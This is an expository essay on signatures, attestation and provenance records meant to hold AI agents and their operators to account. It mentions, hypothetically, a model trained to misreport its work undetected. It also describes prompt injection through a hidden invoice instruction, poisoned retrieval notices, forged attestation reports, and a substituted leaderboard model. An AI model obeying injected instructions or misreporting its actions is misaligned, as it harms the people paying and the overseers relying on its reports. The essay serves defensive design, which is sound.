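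*Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*, by Kim, Park and Baek, describes a timing problem in the basic protocol. After step 2 the agent could wait until Birch has given up and deleted C, then submit K. The agent would have full proof that Birch received the order, though Birch could no longer read it. A deadline prevents this, but if the third party removes keys at 18:00, the agent can submit K at 17:59 and jam Birch's connection for a minute. Kim and colleagues therefore let Birch write an earlier time, such as 12:00, into its receipt. If the third party publishes the key by then, Birch has at least six hours to collect it; otherwise the receipt is void. This works only if all three parties' clocks agree.

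Involving a third party in every exchange is a burden for an agent that places thousands of orders. Zhou and Gollmann's *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (1997) describes a later variant that involves the third party only when one side fails to get its evidence.

### "My key was stolen"

When Birch produces the signed order, the operator may claim that a thief signed it. How believable this is depends largely on where the operator kept the key. Malicious software can copy a key from an ordinary file and leave no trace. McCullagh and Caelli cite a method for finding keys on a disk by looking for unusually random data. A security chip can generate a key and never release it, so the operator would have to claim that someone misused the chip itself. That is still possible, because malicious software on the connected computer can use the chip to sign.

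An owner who discovers that a signing key was stolen asks the certificate authority to revoke the key's certificate, and the authority publishes the revocation. Revocation shouldn't cancel older signatures, since anyone could then escape a bad contract by revoking their own key. But a thief can backdate a forged order, so a relying party needs independent proof, such as a trusted timestamp from an outside service, that the signature existed before the revocation.

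Suppose the operator signs an order for Birch's paper on Monday, and Birch has the signature timestamped that day. The price of paper halves on Tuesday. On Wednesday the operator revokes its key and says a thief has had it since Sunday. The timestamp proves that the signature existed on Monday, but not who had the key then. Birch needs other evidence, such as a record that the operator's warehouse accepted the paper.

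### Who has to prove it

In common-law countries, a person who relies on a disputed handwritten signature normally has to prove that it is genuine. A signer who admits signing can still escape the contract by showing fraud or undue influence. McCullagh and Caelli objected that technical definitions of non-repudiation removed these defences, or at least made the supposed signer disprove the signature. They pointed out that a witness to a handwritten signature watches the person sign, while a certificate authority only vouches for the key and isn't there when someone uses it. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012) blames the stronger claims about non-repudiation on some engineers and on the marketing staff of e-signature vendors.

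The United Nations' model law on electronic commerce lets a recipient who has properly applied an agreed checking procedure treat a message as the sender's, unless the recipient knew or should have known otherwise. McCullagh and Caelli read this as putting the burden of proof on the supposed signer. Australia's 1999 law instead bound people only to messages they had sent or authorized, which left the burden on the recipient. McCullagh and Caelli argued that neither rule was workable on ordinary computers, because neither side could show whether malicious software had used the key. They wanted people to sign on systems whose source code had been examined by independent evaluators.

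The European Union's 2014 regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, partly follows this advice. Its highest grade of signature, the qualified electronic signature, requires a certificate from a supervised provider and a certified signing device. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, so the signer can still dispute it. National law largely settles who must prove what. In Germany, a verified qualified signature counts as genuine unless facts raise serious doubt that the key's owner made the declaration.

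This is a fair compromise for people, although a certified device doesn't guarantee that the signer understood the document. The device must not alter the data or prevent the signer from seeing it first, but it doesn't need its own screen. A person can therefore approve one amount on an infected computer while the device signs another. Under eIDAS, only a human being can make an electronic signature, so an AI agent can't be the signer. A company can use an electronic seal instead, and a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data is intact and came from that company.

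### A genuine camera signs an invented picture

A signature can mislead even if nobody has stolen the key. In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work had to be highly trustworthy. Within weeks a photographer, Adam Horshack, made his camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

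PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains how Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign a picture it hadn't taken. He converted the picture into Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a file from a second Z6 III that had no signing certificate. He then used that file in the certified camera's multiple-exposure mode, and the camera signed the result with its genuine key, which had never left the camera.

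Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the company's email to customers, which warned that the credentials on their images no longer counted as proof of origin. This meant honest photographers lost their evidence too. The revocation had little immediate effect on the pug picture, because the available tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made the tools check, his pictures failed. Cameras that already had certificates could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's service.

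In May, Canon (2026) began introducing a comparable system that adds trusted timestamps. If an update introduces a fault, timestamps can show which photographs cameras signed before the update. They wouldn't have helped with the Nikon photographs, because Nikon's fault was there from the first day.

### Whose key signs for an agent

An AI agent has much the same problem as the camera, since its software signs whatever action the model chooses. Suppose an invoice from Acme contains a hidden instruction to send £900 to a new account, and the model follows it. The software writes and signs the payment request, and the bank finds that the signature is valid and the certificate hasn't been revoked. Replacing the key wouldn't help, because nobody stole it and the software would use the new key to sign the payment requested by the next such invoice.

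The operator can truthfully say that it never meant to make the payment, but not that somebody else sent the request. The UN model law attributes a message to its originator if it was sent by a system programmed by or for the originator to operate automatically. That rule would probably cover the payment request, although a contract may divide the loss differently.

Who controls the key determines what the signature shows.

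| Who controls the key | What a valid signature suggests | Who could misuse the key |
|---|---|---|
| User, on a phone or security chip | The user's device signed this request | Anyone who can unlock the device or deceive the user |
| Model, if someone puts the key in its instructions | Very little | Anyone who gets the model to reveal the key |
| Harness | This installation of the agent sent the request | The operator, an intruder, or an attacker who steers the model |
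| Operator, through a central signing service | Someone with access to the service requested a signature | The operator's staff and any agent with access |

A platform that runs agents for many customers can also sign on their behalf. Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a draft from an Anthropic employee, gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. The agent gets access by presenting a grant that the platform has signed for the agent's customer. The signature shows that the platform vouched for the agent, so a customer could still argue that the platform was wrong.

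Sometimes the party under scrutiny shouldn't hold the signing key. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) define experiment non-repudiation. A reported result has this property if a tamper-evident record ties its numbers to one specific computation that ran, and the author can't alter or deny that record afterwards. The definition covers researchers' results, including those from tests of agents, but not an agent's own payments or emails.

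Keita and Homan require an independent service to hold the signing key, because an author with the key could sign any numbers. Suppose the service observes a run and signs its record R. If R* is any other record, they bound an attacker's chance of passing it off as genuine by

Pr[R* passes the check and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

where ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero. But the bound assumes that R is what the service really observed, and Keita and Homan acknowledge that a compromised operating system can supply false readings. An author can also run experiments where the service isn't watching.

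An operator should therefore sign its payment commitments with a key that nobody else can use, because otherwise it can blame someone else. It also needs a signature from a party outside its control to prove what happened during the run.

### Approvals for one exact request

A person can catch an injected payment if their approval covers the details that the attacker would change. Instead of clicking "yes" in a chat window, the manager signs

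H(action ‖ payee's account ‖ amount ‖ invoice number ‖ nonce ‖ expiry time)

where the nonce is a number used only once. (Each field also needs a label, so that two different requests can't produce the same string.) The bank computes the hash of the request it receives and checks it against the manager's signature. If the agent has changed the account, the check fails. If the agent sends the request twice, the bank recognises the nonce. The bank must do the checking itself, because a hostile harness could skip the check.

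European payment law already requires something similar for many online payments. The bank shows the customer the amount and the payee, and the approval code stops working if either changes. The grant in the email approval case named the recipient and the attachment's hash for the same reason.

The manager must also see the real request. If the harness displays "£90 to Acme" but presents the hash of "£900 to Birch" for signature, the manager can't detect the mismatch from the hash. A device or program that the agent doesn't control should therefore display the request.

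### Passing permission along

Agents often hand work to other agents. Suppose a company permits its purchasing agent to spend £1,000 by Friday, and that agent permits a shipping agent to spend £100 of it. Each permission names the key of the agent receiving it and carries the signature of whoever gave it. A courier firm paid by the shipping agent can check three things:

- The company signed the first permission, and the purchasing agent's named key signed the second.
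- The second permission is no broader than the first.
- Neither has expired or been revoked.

The chain shows who gave permission to whom, but not whether the shipping agent has already spent the same £100 elsewhere. The courier can learn that only from someone who keeps a running total.

Most web services use a simpler arrangement based on OAuth 2.0, the standard framework for letting one program act on a user's behalf. An OAuth token can name the user and the agent acting for them, and can list earlier agents in the chain. But the authorization server that issues the token writes this list, so the agents haven't signed their parts. Under the standard, services also shouldn't use the earlier names when deciding on access. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing tokens suit a few steps of delegation within a single organisation,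 but can't adequately limit or verify longer chains across several.

The IETF's current work on agent identity is the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) draft by Kasselman and colleagues. It combines OAuth with existing standards for identifying running software and defines no new protocol. Its last version under the original name dates from 6 July 2026. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the March version required exactly one identifier per agent and called fixed API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". SecureW2 is a vendor, but the objection to fixed keys is sound. At a June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said it felt more like a "shopping list of standards" and wanted it to explain how the parts fit together, especially for authorization (IETF, 2026).

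The choice from that list matters a lot for non-repudiation. An agent can use a certificate to prove its identity to the service when it opens an encrypted connection. But the two sides then protect the requests with shared keys, so a saved copy of a request won't prove to a judge that the agent sent it. With HTTP Message Signatures, another standard on the list, the agent signs parts of each request, and the service can keep the signature as evidence.

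Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator publishes its public keys on its own website. Each request points to those keys and carries a signature that the receiving site can check, so another crawler can't simply claim the operator's name. But the signature may cover little more than the site's address and an expiry time. Someone who copies it could then request other pages on that site until it expires, unless the site rejects repeats. To prove that an agent placed a particular order, the signature must also cover the page address, the type of request and a hash of the order. Even then, it identifies the agent's operator but doesn't prove that a customer authorized the order.

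### A disputed purchase under AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a customer's permission in signed mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out one mandate for what the agent may buy and another for how it may pay. The customer can approve a finished basket or sign limits in advance and leave the rest to the agent.

Suppose Dana is about to board a flight and tells her shopping agent to buy a new printer for less than £150.

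1. The agent drafts two open mandates with the limits and its own public key.
2. A separate screen, which must not run on a language model, shows Dana the limits, and she signs.
3. The agent picks a printer for £140, and the merchant signs a description of the basket.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this purchase, both tied to the basket's hash.
5. The company that holds Dana's payment details checks the payment mandate against her limits and releases a payment credential.
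6. The merchant checks the purchase mandate in the same way and completes the sale. The merchant and its payment processor return receipts.

The printer turns out to be refurbished, and Dana disputes the charge. Whoever checks the evidence recomputes the basket's hash, verifies both mandates and confirms that each receipt matches its mandate. How much these checks help depends on her complaint.

| Dana's complaint | What the records can show |
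|---|---|
| "I never asked for a printer." | Her key signed the limits, so she must argue that someone misused it or that the screen misled her |
| "I asked for a new one." | Whether the signed limits required a new one, but not what she told the agent |
| "The price was £110." | The merchant signed a basket priced at £140 |
| "A web page tricked the agent." | Whether the purchase was within her limits, but not why the agent chose it |
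| "The box was empty." | Nothing about the contents of the box |

If the limits required a new printer and the basket listed a refurbished one, the merchant should have refused the sale, and the records show its mistake. But if the agent left "new" out of the mandate and Dana didn't notice, every check passes. Dana can also set a limit only if someone has defined it precisely enough for the merchant's software to test.

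AP2's mandates can prove that Dana's key signed certain limits and that the purchase satisfied them, but not that the limits expressed what she wanted. AP2's overview therefore claims too much when it promises "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user". In some cases the mandates may not even prove that her key signed, because the specification also lets merchants rely on a list of trusted agent providers. The evidence then depends on the provider's honesty.

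AP2 doesn't guarantee a fair exchange either. The merchant must return a receipt once it accepts or rejects a mandate, but it already has the agent's signature and could stay silent. The agent must not use the same open mandate for another purchase until it receives a rejection, so a silent merchant can keep an honest agent from using that mandate elsewhere. A hostile agent could ignore this rule and show the mandate to two merchants. Each merchant's check would pass, though the company holding Dana's payment details might notice if both requests reached it.

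The specification also allows one company to play every role. If the same firm runs the agent, the approval screen, the shop and the payment service, it controls all the signatures unless Dana's key is in hardware that the firm can't use.

There is little evidence yet of how AP2 performs in real disputes. In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. In July, Lumar (2026) found early pilots but no verified production deployment by an outside company.

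Dana's bank could also have trouble getting the evidence. The payment mandate contains only the basket's hash. Under the specification, the merchant or the shopping agent is supposed to supply the basket itself. The bank could use the hash to detect a substitute, but version 0.2 provides no automatic way to obtain the original and leaves it to others to set how long it must be kept.

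## Having outsiders or hardware vouch for what is running

AP2's mandates can show that an agent's key signed a purchase, but not which program used the key. An operator could document a harness that requires a manager's approval for payments above £500, then run one without that check using the same key. To know which one is running, an outsider needs external attestation, a statement about a participant from hardware or an institution that the participant doesn't control. Hardware can identify the software on a machine, and institutions can vouch for facts that hardware can't measure, such as whether a doctor has a licence.

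### One exchange between a bank and a server

In remote attestation, a chip signs a measurement of the software that a machine has loaded, and someone elsewhere checks it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary. The IETF published it as RFC 9334. One of its examples is a bank that refuses to deal with a machine unless it knows the machine is in a good state.

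Suppose a bank accepts payment requests only from agents that run version 7 of a particular harness. Five roles are involved:

- The attester is the operator's server, which produces the evidence.
- The endorser is the chip's manufacturer, which certifies that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
- The reference value provider is the harness's publisher, which lists the correct hashes for version 7.
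- The verifier checks the evidence. The bank can do this itself or hire someone.
- The relying party is the bank, which decides whether to accept the payment.

The measuring begins when the server starts. Code in read-only memory hashes the next program before running it, that program hashes the operating system, and the operating system hashes the harness. The chip combines these hashes in a register that software can add to but can't set:

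rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(programᵢ))

This works like the hash chain in a log. The hash of an altered harness is already in the register before the harness runs, and the harness can't remove it. The exchange then has five steps.

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, here a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the nonce, the register's value and a public key that the server generated when it started.
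3. The verifier checks the nonce, and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
4. It compares the register's value with the one it expects for version 7.
5. It sends the bank a signed result. If the bank is satisfied, it accepts payment requests over a connection that only the holder of the matching private key can open.

| Operator's lie | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| It replays a report from before it changed the harness | The old report has the wrong nonce |
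| It substitutes a different harness | The measurement doesn't match the published values |
| It writes a program that imitates the chip | The manufacturer never certified the program's key |
| One server answers the verifier while another sends the payments | The second server doesn't have the private key |

The operator can also collect the verifier's signed result and show it to several banks. This saves time, but each bank has to decide how old a result it will accept. Each bank should also keep its own list of acceptable verifiers, since a hostile operator would choose a lenient one.

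A fresh nonce proves only that the chip signed recently. The measurement it signed may have been taken when the server started, perhaps weeks earlier, and the software's state can change right after the chip signs.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

A match identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is any good. If version 7 has a bug that skips approval for payments in euros, every server running it will still pass the check. The match is useful to a supplier only if somebody competent has read the source code and confirmed that the published program was built from it.

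The chip also measures the harness when it loads, so an intruder who later exploits a flaw in the running harness may leave the measurement unchanged. An instruction hidden in an invoice doesn't alter the harness, so an agent that follows it still passes its next attestation.

If the model runs on the same machine, the chip can hash its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. This exposes a swapped model, but nobody can read a model's purposes from its weights. A model that learned in training to misreport its work would still have a valid hash. Otsuka and colleagues add that identical copies of a model can't be told apart unless hardware ties each copy to a machine. Many agents instead use a model on its provider's servers. The operator's chip can't measure those servers, so the provider would have to attest them separately.

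### Reports that the host writes

Some agent systems offer attestation without special hardware. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a design in which each organisation signs a record of its agents' approved models, tools and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives). With each request, the agent's host sends a signed report of the agent's current setup, which the receiving organisation compares with the record.

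Nguyen and Husain tested the underlying checks in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five models, running most attacks 75 times. With identity, permission and configuration checks all switched on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. The configuration checks stopped every attempt to swap the model, up from none, and every attempt to alter the system prompt, up from 27%. Prompt injection succeeded about half the time with or without them. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain inferred some results from how the checks work. On the eleven they measured throughout, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

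These figures don't show that one organisation can catch another lying. In the simulation, the check ran in the same process as the agent and read its real configuration. The simulation didn't test the released software, which compares signed reports between organisations. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host can send a false report, so a hostile operator could run a cheap model and report the approved one. The design is still useful against a mistaken configuration or an intruder who changes the prompt without taking over the host. But because the host writes the report, a bank should treat it as the operator's own statement.

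### When the operator can open the server

Hardware gives better evidence because the operator can't simply edit what the chip signs. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell confidential computing, which runs a program in an enclave, a protected environment whose memory the hardware encrypts. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page, this is meant to protect the program and its data even from someone who controls the rest of the machine.

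Vouching for what is running is hardest when the person in control can also open the case. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that a device placed between the processor and its memory could collect enough encrypted traffic to reveal secret keys. It worked on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. The device cost less than $1,000 in ordinary parts, The Hacker News (2025) reported, and some of the keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The attack needs physical access, SecurityWeek noted, which an operator has to any server in its own building.

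Some of the stolen keys sign attestation reports. An operator with such a key can run any harness on an unprotected machine and sign a report that the machine is running version 7. The report passes verification because its nonce is fresh, its measurement matches and the manufacturer's certificate is genuine. The researchers also used stolen processor keys to get past Nvidia's protection and run AI workloads outside any enclave while passing attestation.

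Two related attacks on older DDR4 memory had appeared a few weeks earlier. Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50, and WireTap needed equipment that cost less than $1,000. Both also required physical access. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations after TEE.fail. Both companies regard physical attacks as outside what these products protect against. That position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre, but it does not help a supplier who distrusts the server's owner.

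Software flaws are easier to deal with because attestation reports include version numbers, so a verifier can reject machines that lack a patch, though version numbers can't reveal a device attached to the memory. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software-only attack on AMD's protection, and a flaw found in February 2025 that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the processor's internal software. In January 2026, researchers at the German centre CISPA disclosed StackWarp, another software attack on AMD's protection, and AMD issued patches.

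A verifier can reduce the physical risk by trusting particular machines instead of every genuine chip. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe this for devices on premises the verifier considers secure. The bank could require the agent to run at a cloud company and accept only keys the company confirms are in its data centres. The operator would then need help from the cloud company's staff to tamper with the hardware.

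### The double-blind test of Gemini

This arrangement works less well when the cloud company is a party to the dispute. In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a test of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model on Google's own cloud. The main outside evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

Evaluators keep test questions secret because a model that has trained on them gets an inflated score. But sending the questions through Google's ordinary service reveals them to Google, and Google doesn't want to give outsiders its model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how the two sides used an enclave to keep the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the evaluators.

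AVERI hid its prompts, which came from the unused reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google hid the weights and the code that runs the model. The enclave used an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip.

1. One party starts the enclave, and each asks it for a signed hash of its software.
2. Each submits its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
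3. A tool checks that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data outside.
4. Once both sides approve, the weights and prompts enter over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties chose in advance.

The third step relies on the fact that a company's secret is usually how it combines ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers. AVERI could therefore, in principle, confirm that hidden code had no way to send its prompts to Google, and do so without learning what the code did.

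The pilot didn't fully enable outsiders to verify what was running. Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the agreed list. AVERI knew and accepted this limitation. Google publishes the source and expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, but nobody else can build an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

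| Role in RFC 9334 | Who filled it in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Attester | A server in Google's cloud |
| Endorser of the chips | Intel and Nvidia |
| Provider of reference values for the operating system | Google |
| Verifier | Google's attestation service |
| Relying party for the prompts' secrecy | AVERI |

Google filled three of these roles, even though the prompts were supposed to be hidden from it. A hostile Google might have leaked them through code that nobody outside had inspected, or had its own service approve the wrong software. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) therefore goes too far in stating that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

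Google might also have attacked the hardware. TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel TDX, which protected the pilot's memory, without Intel's help, even though Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to defeat an enclave and that inspecting the memory wouldn't reveal its contents. There is no evidence that Google did any of this. The pilot greatly reduced the risk that prompts would reach Google's training data by accident, and made deliberate theft harder but not impossible.

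Secrecy also doesn't establish that Google tested the model its customers use, because nothing in the design ties the weights in the enclave to those on Google's public servers. This kind of substitution has a precedent. Trask and colleagues cite research on a developer that tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the best score, and MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta. To rule out a substitution, Google would have to attest its public servers too and show that the weights have the same hash.

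According to MINT Research, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run, and it then gave Google a confidential report. Neither published a safety score, so the public can assess how the test was done but not how safe the model is. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, although that figure comes from earlier measurements by Nvidia. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger burden. The pilot used a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many working together.

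### Apple's public list of server software

An iPhone owner can't negotiate with Apple and review its code the way AVERI could with Google. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for the phone. In the design Apple announced in June 2024, the phone automatically checks each server and encrypts a request to it only if the server's attested software appears in a public, append-only log.

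Apple promised to publish each logged version of the server software within 90 days, or sooner if an update had replaced it. It later released tools that let researchers run the software on their own computers, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. To send one person's requests to a secret version, Apple would have to list that version in the public log or change the phone's software so that it doesn't check the log. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the sender's internet address and makes it harder to send a chosen person's requests to a compromised server.

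Apple's public log lets anyone look for a software version that shouldn't be there, which the Gemini pilot didn't offer. But Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software on both ends and runs the data centres, whereas Intel and Nvidia vouched for the hardware in the pilot. Apple says that an unaffiliated observer monitors how its servers get their certificates. Users still have to trust that process, and for up to 90 days they may be using software that no outside researcher has seen. Most of the source code isn't public, so researchers often have to work from the compiled programs.

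### Institutions that vouch for one action

Even perfect attestation of an agent's software wouldn't show that a patient can safely take a drug. A doctor prescribing a controlled drug relies on several institutions for such facts, and Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes the same for AI agents. The agent can plan however it likes but has no power to carry out certain actions itself. For a prescription, the process would go like this:

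1. The agent tells a central service, the hub, that it wants to prescribe a drug. The hub returns a random identifier and a list of the facts that other authorities must certify.
2. The agent asks the patient record system, a drug-interaction service and the register of licences for signed statements. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and refuses if any statement is missing.
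4. It applies a fixed rule, for example that the patient is at least 18, the licence is valid and the drugs don't interact.
5. If the rule allows the prescription, the hub issues it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the statements in a tamper-evident log.

This can stop a bad action even when a planted instruction has taken over the agent, because the agent doesn't have the authorities' keys and can't reuse an earlier licence check, which has a different identifier.

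In the published example, though, the drug-interaction service signs a statement that the check succeeded, which includes the identifier but doesn't name the patient or the drug. A hostile agent could ask about a harmless drug and use the answer for a dangerous one, unless the service gets the details from the hub. The authorities could fix this by signing a hash of the full prescription, just as a manager's approval should cover the payee and the amount.

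Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. An authority can sign a false statement or lose its key. A regulator may revoke a licence after the check but before the prescription, so statements need short expiry times. The process can't establish whether the agent has a good reason for the prescription, or whether a series of permitted actions is harmful as a whole. So far there is only a proof of concept, with no published test against attackers.

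Whoever runs the hub can skip its checks. If a hospital runs it, the hub protects the hospital from its agent but doesn't protect a pharmacy from the hospital. The pharmacy would have to check the signed statements itself before supplying the drug.

### Who pays the attester

An attester that the operator picks and pays may lose a customer by refusing to vouch. Certificate authorities have this problem because the websites they certify pay them. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage gives a similar reason for founding the institute, which is that AI companies shouldn't be the only ones to certify their own safeguards.

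AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research. It accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind. An evaluator in this position may still hesitate to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs for the next test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google among the early funders of the software that managed the exchange, and the technical report's lead author is affiliated with both organisations. The report discloses the pilot's weaknesses, but no uninvolved party has repeated the test.

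For audits on a larger scale, Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Pollution audits provide good evidence for this. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors.

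Illinois has passed a law that requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits starting in 2028 and publish summaries of them. If the developer can choose its auditor, the law leaves the main conflict of interest in place.

Chip makers have a conflict of interest too, because they sell confidential computing and also decide which attacks it has to withstand. A bank that relies on Intel's certificate could lose money to an operator that attacked a server in its own building, and Intel could correctly say it had never promised to prevent such an attack.

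## Recording what an agent read

Attestation can identify the harness and sometimes the model, but not what the model read before it acted. Agents usually look things up by retrieval. The agent sends a query to a search system, which ranks short passages from a store of documents and returns the best matches, perhaps ten. The harness then places some of them, perhaps three, in the model's context, the text the model receives. If the agent pays Birch's £900 into the wrong account, someone may have planted a false notice of Birch's bank details, the search may have missed the true notice, or the harness may have dropped it.

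### What the record must hold

An auditor needs to be able to repeat the search later, after the documents have changed.

| Item in the record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The query, exactly as sent | Whether the agent asked a sensible question |
| The time | Which documents existed and which policy applied |
| The index version and search settings | Whether the same search still returns the same passages |
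| A hash of each passage returned | Whether anyone has changed the text since |
| The ranking | Whether someone moved a passage up or down |
| The text that entered the context | What the model could have used |

Designers can easily record the wrong context, because harnesses often shorten passages before the model sees them. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), for example, cuts each document to 900 characters. A hash of the full document can't show whether the model saw a sentence 1,200 characters in, so the record should hold the shortened text or its hash. The model provider's copy of the request is better evidence still.

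To repeat a search, someone has to keep the old index as well as the documents, because two indexes of the same documents can return different results (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, *Atlas*, 2026).

### Whose lies each form exposes

| Form of record | Lies it exposes | Lies it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in the agent's answer | Few, such as a source that doesn't exist | The model cites a document it never opened |
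| Retriever's log | The model's, and the operator's if an outside company runs the retriever | Whoever runs the retriever alters the log |
| Passage signed by its publisher | Changes by the retriever, harness or operator | The publisher signs a falsehood, or someone withholds a passage |
| Proof of a complete result | The search host withholds a match | The index's owner left a document out |
| Notarised web session | The operator invents or alters a page | The website lies, or the notary colludes with the operator |

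Each form of record adds protection against someone the earlier forms rely on to be honest, except that a notarised session doesn't prove the record is complete. Notarised sessions are useful for websites that don't sign anything.

ProvenAI logs a retriever's requests by passing them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between AI applications and outside data. The log holds each request, the documents returned and a fixed identifier for each document, so a reader can replay the search.

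A publisher's signature lets a reader detect changes to a text, whichever system delivered it. But retrieval systems cut documents into passages, and a signature on a whole document can't be verified against a single passage. The publisher can put the passages in a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use, and sign the root. Each passage then comes with its own inclusion proof. A hostile retriever could still serve last year's notice of Birch's bank details with a valid signature, so notices also need expiry dates or a public list of withdrawals.

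*Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes tying every cited passage to a cryptographic manifest, withholding any answer that fails the organisation's policy checks, and signing a receipt for auditors. A receipt signed by the operator can prove which sources the operator named at the time, but not that the search was fair. Nobody has tested the design, and Le Ray acknowledges that its figures, such as answering 95% of requests within 900 milliseconds at no more than 2.2 times the usual cost, are targets.

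### A proof that no match is missing

A search host can return only genuine passages and still withhold the one that matters. A sorted Merkle tree exposes the omission. Suppose a trade register publishes notices of changes to suppliers' bank details, and another company hosts the search. The register sorts six notices by date, builds a tree over them, and signs the root together with the number of notices.

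| Position | Date of notice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 February |
| 2 | 20 February |
| 3 | 5 March |
| 4 | 19 March |
| 5 | 8 April |
| 6 | 2 May |

The tree's entries are Lᵢ = H(dateᵢ ‖ H(noticeᵢ)), so the host can reveal a notice's date without its text. The agent asks for every notice from 1 to 31 March. The host returns notices 3 and 4 in full, the dates and text hashes of notices 2 and 5, and the two hashes L₁ and L₆. The agent then computes

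1. L₂, L₃, L₄ and L₅ from what it received
2. N₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), N₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄) and N₅₆ = H(L₅ ‖ L₆)
3. N₁₋₄ = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)
4. R = H(N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₆)

and compares R with the signed root. Notice 2 is too early and notice 5 is too late. Because the tree is in date order, any match must lie between them, and the agent has both notices that do.

If the host tries to hide the notice of 19 March, it still has to supply L₄, because the agent can't recompute the signed root without it. The agent would then see an unopened entry between 5 March and 8 April and reject the result. The host can also prove that no notice matches a query. If the agent asks about 21 March to 1 April, the host shows that the notices of 19 March and 8 April are neighbours, so there is no notice between them. Avramov and colleagues describe the same general method, in which a prover shows that a value is absent from a sorted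 list by revealing the gap where it would go.

This protects the agent from the host but not from the register, which could leave a notice out of the tree. The register could also file the 19 March notice after the one from May, where a search for March would miss it. Anyone who reads the whole tree can spot a misfiled notice, but not a missing one. The signed root also needs a date, so that the host can't answer from an old tree. It needs outside witnesses to prevent a split view, in which the register shows different trees to different readers.

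### Why similarity search is harder to prove

Most retrieval systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Unlike dates, vectors have no single order, so no sorted list can put every query's closest matches side by side. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* that, with this many numbers, proving that the unsearched space holds nothing closer to the query takes far too many resources.

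Practical systems only approximate the closest matches, because finding the exact ones would take too long. Many link each vector to some of its neighbours and follow the links towards the query until they find nothing closer. Researchers therefore prove only that the host correctly ran an agreed search on an agreed index.

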